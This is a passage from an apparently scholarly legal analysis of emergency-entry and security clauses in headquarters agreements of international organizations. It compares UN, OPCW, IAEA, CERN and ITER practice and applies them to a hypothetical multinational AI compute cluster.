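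The permission lasted only for the construction period and covered only the parts of the site that the UN did not yet occupy. If the agreement had already implied consent to entry in a disaster, as Brandon wrote two years later, the letter would have been unnecessary, especially for an unfinished building. However, the warmth of the reply suggests that the UN was not very worried about firefighters entering.

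By 1967 the UN generally declined to let local authorities inspect its buildings, fire alarms or lifts, especially when they claimed a right to come at any time. Its own staff carried out inspections to meet the safety standards, as they did for new smoke detectors in 1963. The UN made a few exceptions for equipment it could not test itself, such as a window-washing machine, but required advance notice. In its long negotiation over fire inspections in 2005 and 2006, the city was therefore disputing a policy that was already decades old.

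On relatively rare occasions, the UN has invited the New York police onto its premises after violence or other wrongdoing. In 1956 its lawyers advised that the Thai police could investigate a theft at the UN's regional commission in Bangkok if the commission's head authorized them to enter. The UN protested when officials came in without asking. The cases the Secretariat lists include an attempt to question an official at an information centre in 1949, soldiers in the premises of an armistice commission in 1952, an army officer who sealed a UN radio station in 1954, and military police who dragged an official out of the same building in 1956.

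None of these was a rescue, so they show that the UN insists on consent for police and soldiers, but not how it would respond if a fire crew broke down a door. More recent statements have the same limitation. De Serpa Soares cites a UN board of inquiry that examined nine incidents in the Gaza conflict of 2008–2009 and found breaches of inviolability or of the immunity of UN property in seven. The International Court of Justice addressed the inviolability of UN premises again in a 2025 advisory opinion. Any Secretary-General seems unlikely to protest against firefighters who had just saved the building, but a host would be unwise to treat the UN's silence as consent to the next entry.

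One episode suggests that a determined host may not need an emergency exception if it can obtain consent to enter. In 1952 and 1953, while the United States was investigating its own nationals on the UN staff, the Secretary-General let American officials take fingerprints in the UN building and interview staff in their offices. Several delegates objected that the UN was lending its premises to a host to enforce the host's own laws. The Secretary-General answered that anyone in his position needs some latitude to admit national officials when the UN's interests require it. The entry was lawful because he had consented. At the example cluster, the host is one of ten owners, and a rule that depends on consent will protect the other nine only as well as the head of the organization can resist pressure from the host.

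### Necessity as an excuse

Necessity is the excuse in the law of international responsibility that best fits entry to fight a fire. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for the state to comply, but a fire brigade can always comply by staying outside. Distress covers officials who have no other reasonable way to save their own lives or those of people in their care. It might excuse entry if staff are trapped inside, though it is doubtful whether strangers in a burning building are in the firefighters' care.

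The International Law Commission set out the conditions for necessity in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The World Court had already treated an earlier version as customary law in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. A state can plead necessity only if:

- its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril
- the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community
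- the obligation does not itself exclude the plea
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

In Macdonald's example of a fire in a city block, hundreds of people live next door, the flames are spreading, nobody from the organization answers, and hoses in the street cannot reach the source. The host has an essential interest in the lives of its residents, and the peril is grave and imminent. Entry does no serious harm to the organization, which would otherwise lose its office. The plea of necessity should succeed unless the obligation excludes it.

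A fire at the example cluster meets these conditions less easily. If the three halls stand alone in a field and only machines are burning, the peril threatens the organization's property, and the host may have no essential interest of its own to protect. Entry without consent is also not the only way to deal with the fire if officials can ask the duty officer for permission. The Commission read this condition strictly, so the plea fails if another lawful course was open, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Necessity therefore justifies entry to protect the neighbours more readily than entry to protect the organization, whereas an emergency clause usually covers both.

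Necessity can justify entry where a clause based on presumed consent would not. Suppose a battery fire is sending toxic smoke towards a town and the duty officer, who has full authority to answer, refuses to open the gate. Under a clause like the Claims Tribunal's, the host cannot presume consent after that refusal. The host can still invoke necessity, which does not depend on consent. If anything, the refusal helps to show that the host had no other way to protect the town.

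The condition most open to argument is whether inviolability rules out a plea of necessity altogether. The organization would say that governments considered an emergency exception in 1961, rejected it because the host would be judge in its own case, and cannot have meant to readmit it as an excuse. The host could answer with Ustor, who wanted the rule on permanent missions to stay unqualified because the general law already covered extreme necessity. It could add that a plea of necessity answers much of Tunkin's objection, because the World Court held in the Danube case that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. The host's argument seems better where lives are at stake, but a tribunal might well side with the organization if a fire threatens only property.

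Even a successful plea of necessity leaves the host worse off than a clause presuming consent would. Firefighters who enter within the terms of such a clause commit no breach, whereas a host that relies on necessity has done something normally wrongful and must prove each condition afterwards. The excuse lasts only as long as the peril, and the host may still owe compensation for damage. Necessity also gives little help to a host that acts on suspicion, because the Court in the Danube case required a peril that was established at the time, not merely feared as possible. An unconfirmed report of a cyberattack would probably not be enough.

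### National security clauses

National security clauses differ because the parties have agreed to them in advance. The one in the European patent protocol is a reservation with no procedure attached, but Switzerland's agreements with the International Labour Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization require the government, if it uses the clause, to contact the organization as soon as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on how to protect the organization's interests.

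Security clauses have some support. A Council of Europe committee thought in 1969 that a host should keep the right these clauses give it, provided that it generally consults the organization and takes account of its interests. In an article on the United States as host to the UN, Zoller (1989) argued for a security exception. Dikker Hupkes objects that such a clause technically permits a host to "violate" inviolability, and that the meaning of national security varies between governments and with the political mood.

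He reads the patent protocol as letting a state act when it considers this necessary, which may concede too much to the host. The protocol refers to precautions "necessary" for security, not to those the state considers necessary. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the World Court relied on this difference in wording when it held that it could review whether security measures were necessary. A tribunal applying the protocol could do the same. The word "precautions" also gives the organization some protection, because it fits a cordon or a temporary shutdown better than the permanent removal of 100,000 chips.

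Even on this narrower reading, a security clause gives the host much more freedom to act than an emergency clause. An emergency clause depends on an event at the premises, such as a fire, which outsiders can usually confirm or disprove, whereas a security clause depends on the host's own interests, and the evidence may be secret. A security clause can also qualify every promise in the agreement, including immunity of property, while an emergency clause qualifies only the rule on entry. A host could therefore invoke a security clause to cut off the power, block exports of equipment or take control of the machines without mentioning an emergency.

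The difference is greater for AI than for patents or labour standards. A government could much more easily argue that its security is threatened by a cluster training models that can find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems than by a patent office. If the example cluster's agreement contained the patent protocol's sentence, the nine other owners would gain little from negotiating hard over the definition of a fire.

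### The American security reservation

A similar opening may exist outside the signed text. In 1947 Congress authorized the UN's headquarters agreement through a joint resolution, Public Law 357. Section 6 of the resolution provides that nothing in the agreement weakens the right of the United States "to safeguard its own security" and to control completely the entry of foreigners into any part of its territory other than the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes to and from it. This may reserve a general right to protect American security and a separate right to control immigration, or it may reserve only a single power over foreigners who want to go somewhere other than the UN.

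By 1953 the United States was claiming that it could keep individuals from reaching the UN on security grounds. Stavropoulos (1953) wrote the memo *Status of Headquarters* to prepare Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld for a conversation with President Eisenhower. He warned that if the United States could reserve its security in such broad language, every immunity of the headquarters would be "subject to unilateral revocation on security grounds".

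Stavropoulos, who headed the UN's legal department, denied that there was any such reservation. He said the congressional committees had made clear that they wanted no interference with travel to and from the headquarters, even where this conflicted with immigration law. The American representative had indicated to the General Assembly that no reservation was involved, and the United States had not asserted one in the first several years. The committees had also identified two ways the agreement itself let the country protect its security: visas valid only for the headquarters and its surroundings, and an agreed procedure for deporting people who abused their right to stay. Stavropoulos was arguing his own side's case, but his point about American conduct is a good one, because a government that believed it had reserved so broad a right would probably have said so earlier.

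The argument was never settled. In 1988 the United States relied on the same law to refuse a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so he could speak.

These disputes concerned people's entry into the country rather than officials' entry into UN premises. On the narrow reading, Section 6 does not affect the rule that police need the Secretary-General's consent. On the broad reading, it could override both that rule and the immunity of property, which would make it as wide as a security clause. It is still a weaker basis for entry than a security clause, because one party to a bilateral treaty cannot change its terms without the other's consent, and the UN has consistently denied consenting to this change. American officials might nevertheless feel bound by their own statute. The other nine owners of the example cluster should therefore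 read the law by which the host's parliament approves the headquarters agreement, and object to any reservation in it before they ship the chips.

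## Reading an emergency clause word by word

Most emergency clauses are only a sentence or two long. A fire crew's right to break a window can therefore depend on whether the clause says "disaster" or "emergency", and on whether it applies when officials cannot reach the head of the organization or when they cannot obtain consent.

### The rule of interpretation

*Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Villiger, 2009) reproduces the convention's general rule of interpretation, Article 31. An interpreter must in good faith give the words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and annexes, and any agreement the parties made in connection with it. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning. The drafting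 history may be used only to confirm a reading or to resolve a text that is otherwise obscure or absurd.

The 1969 convention covers only treaties between states, so it does not cover a headquarters agreement, which has an organization on one side. The convention written for such treaties, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), is not in force. This makes little difference because, as the law firm Aceris Law notes, lawyers generally regard the rules of interpretation as customary law.

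Some headquarters agreements state their own purpose. Article 27 of the chemical weapons organization's agreement with the Netherlands (OPCW, 1997) requires the agreement to be interpreted in the light of its "primary purpose", which is to let the organization do its work "fully and efficiently". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's agreement has almost the same sentence (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag inzake de zetel van het Permanente Hof van Arbitrage*, 1999). The organization's lawyer would take this as an instruction to read every exception to inviolability narrowly. The host's lawyer would answer that an organization cannot work efficiently if its building burns down. Both arguments have merit, because the stated purpose supports entry that saves the building but not entry that serves only the host.

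The parties can also settle the meaning of an unclear phrase by exchanging notes. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de zetel van het Permanente Hof van Arbitrage* (2026) prints a note of 7 July 2026 in which the Permanent Court of Arbitration explained how it understood several articles of its agreement when sanctions apply. The Dutch foreign ministry accepted that reading six days later. The notes do not concern fires, but a similar exchange could settle most of the questions below.

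### The triggering event

The Claims Tribunal's agreement and the consular convention both use the phrase "fire or other disaster". The word "other" makes fire an example of a disaster, so anything else that counts should resemble a fire, such as an explosion, a flood or a collapsing floor. On a narrow reading, the event must also be large. Dikker Hupkes assumes that medical emergencies are not excluded. This is humane, but it stretches the meaning of "disaster", since few people would use that word for one employee's heart attack.

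Most of the later Dutch agreements use the word "emergency", which easily covers a heart attack. Read broadly, it also covers a bomb threat, a chemical spill or an armed intruder. But the mention of fire suggests a physical danger, so a host could hardly rely on a political or financial emergency.

The test-ban commission's agreement with Austria uses "fire or life-threatening emergency", without "other". Any fire is enough, even a smouldering bin in an empty room, but any other event must threaten somebody's life. If a water main bursts at night and floods an archive with nobody inside, Austrian officials cannot presume permission to enter, whereas under "fire or other disaster" they probably could. They can presume it for a heart attack, which "fire or other disaster" probably would not cover, so neither wording is simply wider than the other. The commission could argue that the fire must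 threaten life as well, but "fire or other life-threatening emergency" would have been a more natural way to write that.

The widest trigger in the Dutch agreements is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's, "any situation posing an immediate threat to life or property". It is not limited to dangers like fire, and it does not specify whose property must be threatened. A burst pipe qualifies. On a broad reading, so does a burglar stealing computers, which would let in the police as well as the fire brigade. The main restraint is the word "immediate", which excludes dangers that are serious but slow. Argentina's text for special missions is at the other extreme, requiring a disaster that seriously endangers public safety. A fire that could destroy one office but not spread further might fail that test.

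Few of these clauses specify where the fire must be. At the 1961 conference, Waldron gave the example of a fire in the building next to an embassy, which the words "in case of fire" could cover. A host might then presume consent to run hoses across an organization's roof to fight a fire next door. That seems defensible if the fire is likely to spread to the organization's building. If the wind is blowing the other way, the action does not protect the premises, and the host would do better to ask for consent or plead necessity.

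The rest of an agreement can also narrow the trigger. United Nations (1976), an agreement with Japan on the headquarters of the UN University in Tokyo, has a broad emergency clause in Section 6. In a memorandum signed the same day, the university undertook to help the Japanese authorities arrest suspects and collect evidence, and the Rector undertook to waive inviolability as far as this required. The memorandum is part of the context for interpreting the clause, and the parties would not have needed to provide for a waiver if the clause already let the police in to deal with ordinary crime. The clause is therefore better read as covering physical danger, including danger caused by a crime such as arson.

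### "Requiring prompt protective action"

Dikker Hupkes treats "requiring prompt protective action" as a test of severity, separate from whether an emergency has occurred. The full phrase, "fire or other emergency requiring prompt protective action", presents fire as one of the emergencies that require such action, though a host might argue that the test applies only to the "other" emergencies and that any fire is enough. If sprinklers put out a fire on Saturday, investigators who arrive on Monday to find the cause are not taking prompt protective action, so they need ordinary consent.

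On the narrowest reading of "requiring", the host may not presume consent while the organization's own staff can cope, for example when a guard with an extinguisher is dealing with a burning wastepaper basket. A fire officer would object that people often think a fire is out when it is still burning inside a wall, so checking for hidden embers is itself protective. The fire officer's reading seems better for fires, where a short delay can do great harm. The narrow reading is more persuasive for a water leak that the building's engineer has already isolated.

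The test-ban commission's clause omits the phrase. Austrian firefighters can therefore presume permission to enter even if the commission's guards have the fire under control, although the commission can then tell them to leave.

A host might also argue for a broader reading of "requiring" by pointing to its duty to protect the premises. The Dutch agreement on the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, rules out that argument. In the text printed in Tractatenblad (2016), the host must take the necessary action to protect the premises against fire or other emergencies, but this duty is "subject to" the preceding paragraphs, which include the emergency clause. The rules on entry therefore take priority over the duty to protect, which avoids the contradiction Elias complained of.

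### Existing and expected emergencies

The basic clause applies "in case of fire". On a strict reading, a crew that breaks in after mistaking steam from a kitchen vent for smoke has entered without consent, even if the decision seemed reasonable from the street.

The longer version protects the crew because it also applies when the authorities have "reasonable cause to believe" that an emergency has occurred or "is about to occur". This wording appears in the UN University's agreement, so it is at least eighteen years older than the Yugoslavia tribunal's. "Reasonable cause" requires facts that would persuade a sensible official, so an honest but foolish belief is not enough. The facts need only support the belief at the time, so the entry remains lawful even if the alarm turns out to be false.

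"About to occur" leaves more room for interpretation. A narrow reading requires the danger to be developing already, as when a neighbouring fire has reached the party wall. A broad reading also covers a credible warning of a bomb set for tomorrow morning. The agreements of the Dutch courts and tribunals limit the harm of the broad reading, because officials may presume consent only if they cannot contact the head of the organization in time. The further off the emergency is, the harder it is to show that the head could not be reached before it. The UN University's clause has no such condition, so the meaning of "about to" matters much more there.

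Elsewhere in the same agreement, the drafters used "reasonable cause" more carefully. If the Japanese authorities have reasonable cause to believe that the university's official mail contains forbidden or dangerous materials, they may open it in front of a university representative. They may do so without the representative only if the materials appear to present "an immediate physical danger". The university could argue that its emergency clause should require similar immediacy, since it also lets officials act without the university. Japan could reply that the drafters knew how to write that requirement and left it out of Section 6. The wording supports Japan, though the university's reading fits better with the idea of an emergency.

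Dikker Hupkes suggests that the purpose of emergency clauses may allow preventive entry in certain circumstances even under the basic version, but Dutch practice gives good reason to doubt this. In 2007 the Netherlands accepted the basic version for the Benelux trademark office and the longer one for the International Criminal Court, so it presumably saw a difference between them. This evidence is limited, because the trademark office took no part in the court's negotiations. The disagreement also matters less than it seems to, because a gas leak is already an emergency before anything explodes, so the basic clause covers it. The longer version also covers false alarms and warnings of events that have not begun.

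### Trying to reach the head of the organization

Clauses that require officials to try to contact the head of the organization word this condition differently. The Lebanon tribunal's clause applies if neither the Registrar nor a designated member of staff "can be contacted in time". The chemical weapons organization's applies "if he or his authorised representative cannot be reached in time", where "he" is the Director-General. Read literally, the second condition is met if the Director-General is on a plane, even if the representative is standing at the gate, because one of the two cannot be reached. Tribunals are unlikely to accept that reading, because it would make the representative useless, but the "neither ... nor" wording avoids the argument.

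"In time" must mean in time for the protective action to work. That may be two or three minutes if flames are at a window, or an hour if cooling water is leaking slowly. Dikker Hupkes requires "a serious effort" to make contact. A demanding organization would expect the host to call every number it has been given before anyone cuts a lock. The host would say that one call from the dispatcher is enough while the fire engine is on its way. One call is reasonable if the building is visibly burning, but the less urgent the danger, the more calls the host should make.

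Some clauses, not all of them old, omit the condition. *The European Union and European Atomic Energy Community (Immunities and Privileges) (Scotland)* (2021), domestic legislation about the EU delegation's premises, lets officials presume permission in "fire or other emergencies requiring prompt protective action" without trying to reach anyone. Even where a clause does not require it, Dikker Hupkes strongly recommends asking for express consent if there is any time. He also thinks that, given good faith and the duty to cooperate, the host should notify the head of the organization as soon as circumstances permit.

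### When the head of the organization refuses

Suppose the head answers the telephone and forbids the crew to enter. Under the Lebanon tribunal's wording, the host cannot presume consent because it has contacted the Registrar, so the ordinary rule applies.

The Claims Tribunal's wording is less clear. Officials may assume consent only if "it has not been possible to obtain the express consent" of the President or a designee. A host could argue that the President's refusal made consent impossible to obtain. This reading would make the request a formality, because the host could enter whatever the answer. It also fits badly with the word "assumed", since a host cannot in good faith assume that the President consents after hearing the President refuse.

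The history of the phrase supports the same reading. Argentina proposed it for special missions in 1968 to restrict a broader presumption, so it is unlikely to have meant to give hosts a way to override a refusal. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Commission to the General Assembly*, in its commentary on the draft that Argentina was amending, considered a dispute over access between the head of a special mission and the local authorities. It said the authorities could ask the sending state's permanent ambassador for permission. The commentary was not about fires in particular, but it shows that the Commission responded to the problem of a refusal by sending the host to someone more senior. A host refused entry by a duty officer could likewise telephone the Director General.

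The Claims Tribunal's wording helps the host when the President neither agrees nor refuses. If the President asks for twenty minutes to consult a lawyer while the roof is burning, the host has reached the President but has not been able to obtain consent, so it may assume consent under this agreement. It probably could not do so under a clause that applies only when officials cannot contact the head of the organization.

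Clauses that do not require an attempt at contact are harder to interpret. The test-ban commission's clause uses the permissive phrase "may, however, be presumed" and obliges officials to leave if the commission asks. If Austria could ignore a refusal at the door, its firefighters could enter, but the commission could then tell them to leave. It makes more sense to give the refusal the same effect as a request to leave.

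The UN University's clause gives the host its strongest case for entry, because consent "shall" be assumed in a fire and the clause does not then require officials to leave. Japan could argue that the clause treats consent as given whatever the Rector actually wants. The university could reply that the same section begins by requiring the Rector's consent, and that consent should be presumed only when the Rector has not answered. Japan seems to have the better argument if there really is a fire. If officials only believe there is one, a Rector who refuses entry and explains that the smoke comes from a theatre machine in the lecture hall may leave them without reasonable cause for that belief.

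### The chemical weapons organization's Article 7(5)

The first sentence of Article 7(5) of the OPCW's agreement preserves Dutch fire regulations. The second contains the presumption of consent, which does not itself mention a fire, an emergency or any other event.

The second sentence cannot be read on its own. If it were, Dutch officials could enter for any purpose whenever they could not reach the organization, and a tax inspector could enter on a public holiday. The preceding paragraph requires anyone with legal authority to enter to obtain "prior express permission", and that requirement would give little protection if it lapsed whenever the Director-General was unavailable.

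One way to limit the presumption is to read it with the sentence before it, so that officials may presume consent only in order to apply fire regulations. That reading fits the layout of the paragraph, but the result is odd. Fire regulations are mostly about exits, alarms and inspections, and an inspector can nearly always wait, whereas the words "in time" make sense only if delay would cause harm. Dikker Hupkes separates the two sentences for a similar reason, that an emergency has no logical connection with fire regulations. He calls the second sentence an emergency clause, but read on its own, it refers to an emergency only by implication, in the words "in time".

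The surrounding paragraph is about fire, and "in time" implies an urgent danger, so the presumption is best read as covering a fire or a very similar danger that requires entry before anyone can answer. On this reading, officials must also try to reach the Director-General first, although Dikker Hupkes says otherwise.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's agreement, signed two years later, repeats the sentence on fire regulations and begins the next one with "In addition in any situation posing an immediate threat to life or property". The Netherlands might argue that the new words show what was missing in 1997, while the OPCW might argue that they only spell out what both sides had always understood. Comparing the two agreements cannot settle this, but the answer matters less because of a separate arrangement attached to the OPCW's agreement. If the Netherlands later gives any intergovernmental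 organization more favourable terms than the comparable ones in the OPCW's agreement, it must extend them to the OPCW. So either Article 7(5) is already limited to urgent dangers, or the arbitration court's clause is more favourable and the OPCW can ask for the same limit.

A lawyer should also be wary of relying too heavily on how the English text divides its sentences. The OPCW's agreement is equally authentic in seven languages, including Dutch and French, while the arbitration court's is authentic only in English. If another version of the OPCW's agreement joins the two sentences more closely or separates them more clearly, a tribunal would have to reconcile it with the English. Anyone with a dispute about Article 7(5) should therefore read the Dutch and French texts too.

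### "Necessary" entry

The agreements of the criminal courts and the Joint Investigative Mechanism presume consent to "any necessary entry". The Europol and Eurojust agreements omit "necessary". Dikker Hupkes sees no practical difference, because an emergency clause by its nature covers only the entry needed to address the emergency. That is probably right, but the express word is still useful to an organization, which can point to it instead of arguing from the clause's purpose.

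The ordinary meaning of "necessary" is milder than the strict meaning used in the customary plea of necessity, which requires that no other course be open. Under the strict meaning, firefighters would have to stay outside if they could reach the flames from a ladder in the street. A clause intended for people acting in a hurry should not oblige them to try everything else first, but a host would go too far if it treated every useful entry as necessary. The word can also limit who comes in and how far they go. Firefighters may be necessary on the burning floor when a tax official is not. Other provisions largely govern what officials may touch or take away once they are inside.

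The adjective also gives a tribunal something to review, because the clauses do not refer to entry that the host "considers" necessary. The International Court of Justice relied on that difference in wording in Nicaragua v. United States.

### The duty to leave on request

Under the test-ban commission's agreement, officials who entered with presumed permission must leave "immediately" if the Executive Secretary, or someone acting for the Executive Secretary, asks them to. The Scottish legislation contains the same rule. Both texts expressly cover people who relied on the presumption, so the host cannot claim that only invited guests must leave.

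The duty to leave immediately has no exception for a fire that is still burning, so on a literal reading a crew would have to stop fighting the fire and go. But "immediately" can hardly require firefighters to abandon a trapped colleague or take a dangerous staircase. On a sensible reading they may take the time to withdraw safely, but not to put out the fire first. They also cannot step outside and presume permission again because of the same fire, since that would make the duty to leave meaningless. If the fire threatens the neighbours, the host may still be able to plead necessity, despite the difficulties of that plea.

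The OPCW and the arbitration court similarly require anyone who enters "with the permission" of the head of the organization to leave when asked. Neither text makes clear whether presumed consent counts as permission. The duty should still apply to entry on presumed consent under both texts, because a host that relies on consent to enter cannot easily deny having it when asked to leave. The Netherlands could argue otherwise, particularly in the OPCW's case, where the preceding sentence refers to express permission.

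The Lebanon tribunal's emergency clause does not require officials who have entered to leave. The tribunal can still argue that consent is presumed only while officials cannot contact the Registrar or the designated member of staff, so the presumption ends when one of them arrives and objects. The host would answer that the clause covers entry, which was lawful when it took place. The tribunal's argument is stronger, since the Registrar could probably withdraw real consent, and presumed consent should not give officials a firmer right to stay than real consent does.

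### Who decides whether there is an emergency

The host is the first to decide whether an emergency exists and requires prompt protective action, because its officials are outside the premises. Dikker Hupkes accepts that this gives the host considerable discretion. The test becomes more objective afterwards, but he would still presume that the authorities' judgment and expertise were adequate unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. He bases this on the principle of good faith, which the World Court applied to relations between an organization and its host in its 1980 opinion on the World Health Organization and Egypt.

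The principle is sound, but he may draw too generous a conclusion from it. None of the clauses compared here provides that the host's judgment prevails, and good faith binds the host as much as the organization. Deference makes most sense when the host's decision rests on expertise. A tribunal should hesitate to overrule an experienced fire officer's assessment of smoke at a window, but it has less reason to defer to a ministry that sends in officials based on a report nobody else has seen. Under the longer clauses, the tribunal would ask what the officials knew at the time and whether it gave them reasonable cause. Under the basic ones, it would have to ask whether there was actually an emergency, and it could excuse an honest mistake only through the kind of deference that Dikker Hupkes describes.

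Under the OPCW's agreement, if the organization and the Netherlands dispute whether Dutch law is inconsistent with one of the organization's regulations, the organization's view prevails until the dispute is settled. The CTBTO agreement has the same rule. Neither agreement extends it to disputes over whether there is an emergency. That was probably deliberate, because a fire has to be fought before three arbitrators could reach a decision. The host's first decision therefore takes effect at once, and a later ruling can establish that it was wrong but cannot undo the entry.

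### Smoke at night under four clauses

At half past two on a Sunday morning, a taxi driver reports smoke coming from a third-floor window of an organization's office building. The fire crew sees smoke but no flames. The night guard has no authority to let them in, and the head of the organization does not answer the telephone. The firefighters force the door and find an overheated ventilation motor but no fire. After they switch off the motor, the head of the organization calls back and tells them to leave.

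Under the Claims Tribunal's clause, the crew was right to telephone before it forced the door. It should also have tried the President's designee if it had a number. The motor is a harder problem, because it was neither a fire nor a disaster, and the clause does not protect a reasonable mistake. The Netherlands has breached the agreement on the strictest reading, but not on Dikker Hupkes's approach, since smoke at a window is good evidence of a fire and nothing suggested otherwise. A tribunal would very probably prefer his approach here. The crew should leave when the President rings, because it can now ask for express consent and the President has refused it.

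Under the test-ban commission's clause, the crew could have entered without telephoning anyone. The motor would still be a problem, because an overheated machine on an empty floor is neither a fire nor a threat to life, and the crew would need the same deference to its judgment. If the Executive Secretary calls and asks it to leave, the crew must do so at once, even if it wants to stay until the motor has cooled.

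The Lebanon tribunal's clause applies most easily to the motor. The smoke gave the crew reasonable cause to believe that there was a fire, even though it had a harmless explanation. But the crew had to try the designated member of staff as well as the Registrar, so a single unanswered call might not be enough if there was time for another. The necessary entry covers the stairs, the third floor and perhaps a look at the floor above, but not the basement archive. Once the Registrar has called, the host no longer has a basis for presuming consent.

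The UN University's clause is the easiest for the crew. The firefighters don't have to call anybody, the smoke justifies their entry, and the clause does not explicitly require them to leave when the Rector objects. If the third floor had been burning, Japan could have argued that they were allowed to stay and put the fire out over the Rector's objection. But the motor has been switched off, so nothing on the third floor still requires prompt protective action, and they have to leave.

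## Deciding whether an incident at an AI cluster is an emergency

Much of what could go wrong at an AI cluster gives no sign outside the building, unlike an office fire, which produces smoke that a passer-by can report. Sometimes only the people who run the machines can tell whether an incident is dangerous. Austria and the IAEA had a similar problem with the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, where staff handle plutonium and other radioactive material. Their 1982 agreement is the closest precedent for a cluster.

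### The Seibersdorf laboratories

The laboratories belong to the agency's headquarters seat, so Austrian officials normally need the Director General's consent to enter. Much of the 1982 agreement, which the IAEA published in 1990, sets out precautions. Austria and the agency agree on safeguards and record them in technical agreements based on Austrian law and international standards. Either side can have these amended when the law or the science changes. The agency keeps the amount of radioactive material as small as its work allows. It also inspects the laboratories regularly, and Austrian experts may take part. Either side can call for a joint inspection to check the safeguards.

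The agency must inform the Austrian authorities without delay if an incident may involve a radiation danger to people or property. If necessary, it must also ask for help, which Austria must give immediately. Austrian officials may enter without an invitation only if the agency "is unable to bring under control" an incident that requires immediate action to protect people or property from "grave and imminent danger". They may then take the necessary measures, and the two sides must consult as soon as possible.

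Unlike the clauses in Dutch agreements, this last provision does not presume consent. It gives Austria a right to enter, so a refusal at the gate would not defeat it. But Austria has to wait until the agency has failed, so firefighters could not use the provision for a blaze that the laboratory's own staff were putting out. The test-ban commission's clause would let them in. The words "grave and imminent" also appear in the customary plea of necessity, but here Austria does not need an essential interest of its own, because a danger to the agency's property is enough.

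The agreement does not specify who decides that the agency is unable to cope. The agency has better information than Austria, and because it must report incidents and ask for help, its report will usually be the first evidence. If Austria distrusts that report, it can consult its own experts, who may have toured the building and know the safeguards. The agreement does not refer to either side's opinion, so a tribunal would probably determine afterwards whether the agency had in fact been unable to cope.

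An accident in 2008 shows how high the threshold for emergency entry is. Dalton (2008), in *Investigation Into Incident At IAEA's Seibersdorf Laboratory*, reported that pressure in a small sealed sample bottle had contaminated a storage room with plutonium at about 2:30 a.m. The safety system detected the contamination, nobody was working in the room, and the agency saw no sign of a release outside. The agency would have had to tell Austria if the accident might endanger anyone. But even though plutonium had contaminated the room, Austria had no right to enter as long as the agency could contain it.

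### Safety oversight at CERN and ITER

CERN's position in Switzerland was much less detailed at first. Under its 1955 agreement with the Swiss government (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1955), no Swiss official may enter without the Director-General's express consent. The article makes no exception for emergencies, so for decades the main agreement had no rule for a fire. A footnote in the published text cites letters exchanged in 1973, which anyone relying on the article should read. The agreement also reserves a broad power over national security, in a clause like those of the labour and intellectual property organizations.

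France, Switzerland and CERN have since filled the gap with two three-way agreements. The first, which CERN signed with France and the Conseil fédéral suisse (2010), covers radiation and accelerator safety. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss regulators certify that these protect people as well as national rules would. The three meet at least twice a year and agree on a programme of visits, with extra visits when needed. CERN must report significant events immediately, using the international scale for rating nuclear events. According to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), a notice from the French regulator, this gave both hosts their first common legal basis for overseeing CERN. The hosts also keep their security powers. In the English draft that CERN (2010) put to its council, these may include "requesting CERN to suspend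 the operation of its Facilities", but the agreement does not say that the hosts may order a suspension.

The rating scale lets the parties settle much of the argument about how serious an event is in advance. No scale for AI is nearly as widely accepted, so the owner and the host of a cluster would probably have that argument during the incident.

The second agreement, with France and the Conseil fédéral suisse (2016), is about rescue. CERN judges how serious a situation is and can call in the host's emergency services. The services may also enter uninvited, with the Director-General deemed to have consented, if a serious accident, a fire or another event of the same nature requires immediate measures and endangers people or the host states. A danger to CERN's equipment alone is not enough. The only authentic text is French, and *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so a host might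 argue that a cyberattack from CERN endangers its *sécurité*. It would still have to show that a cyberattack is of the same nature as a fire. CERN's *Reinforcing cooperation between the emergency services* (2016) reported that the three sides had started to work through major accident scenarios together, which may do more than the definition to prevent disputes over entry.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France, is more tightly bound by its host's law. Its members are China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) requires the organization to follow French law on nuclear safety, licensing, environmental protection and several related subjects, and the organization's immunities do not reduce that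 duty.

The headquarters agreement, printed in Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), declares the buildings inviolable but provides for regular inspections. France and the Director-General agree on a programme with a minimum and a maximum number of visits, some unannounced. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten a year. The agreement deems the Director-General to have consented to these visits, and to further ones after French inspectors find an anomaly. It also presumes consent in a fire or a similar event that could threaten public safety or that requires immediate measures. Either condition is enough, so the clause is wider than CERN's. Pintat (2008), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that most of the agreement was standard but that it particularly emphasised safety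 and security.

If France believes that ITER is breaking the safety rules and the two sides find no solution within a set time, it may also impose protective measures and, in an urgent case, order ITER to suspend operations. France may act before that time is up if the risk is serious and imminent.

The French regulator has halted work at ITER by withholding an approval, without officials having to force their way in. In November 2013 it set a "hold point", a stage that ITER may not pass without permission, before the welding of the first two sections of the reactor vessel, which engineers regard as irreversible. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reports that on 25 January 2022, a week before the expected approval, the regulator wrote that it could not give it. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022), by ITER's head of safety, explains that the regulator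 wanted more evidence about the concrete slab under the reactor, the radiation maps and the welding method. The regulator had this power because ITER's members accepted French licensing law when they founded the organization. The nine other owners of an AI cluster might be less willing to give one co-owner that power over it.

### Seven incidents at the example cluster

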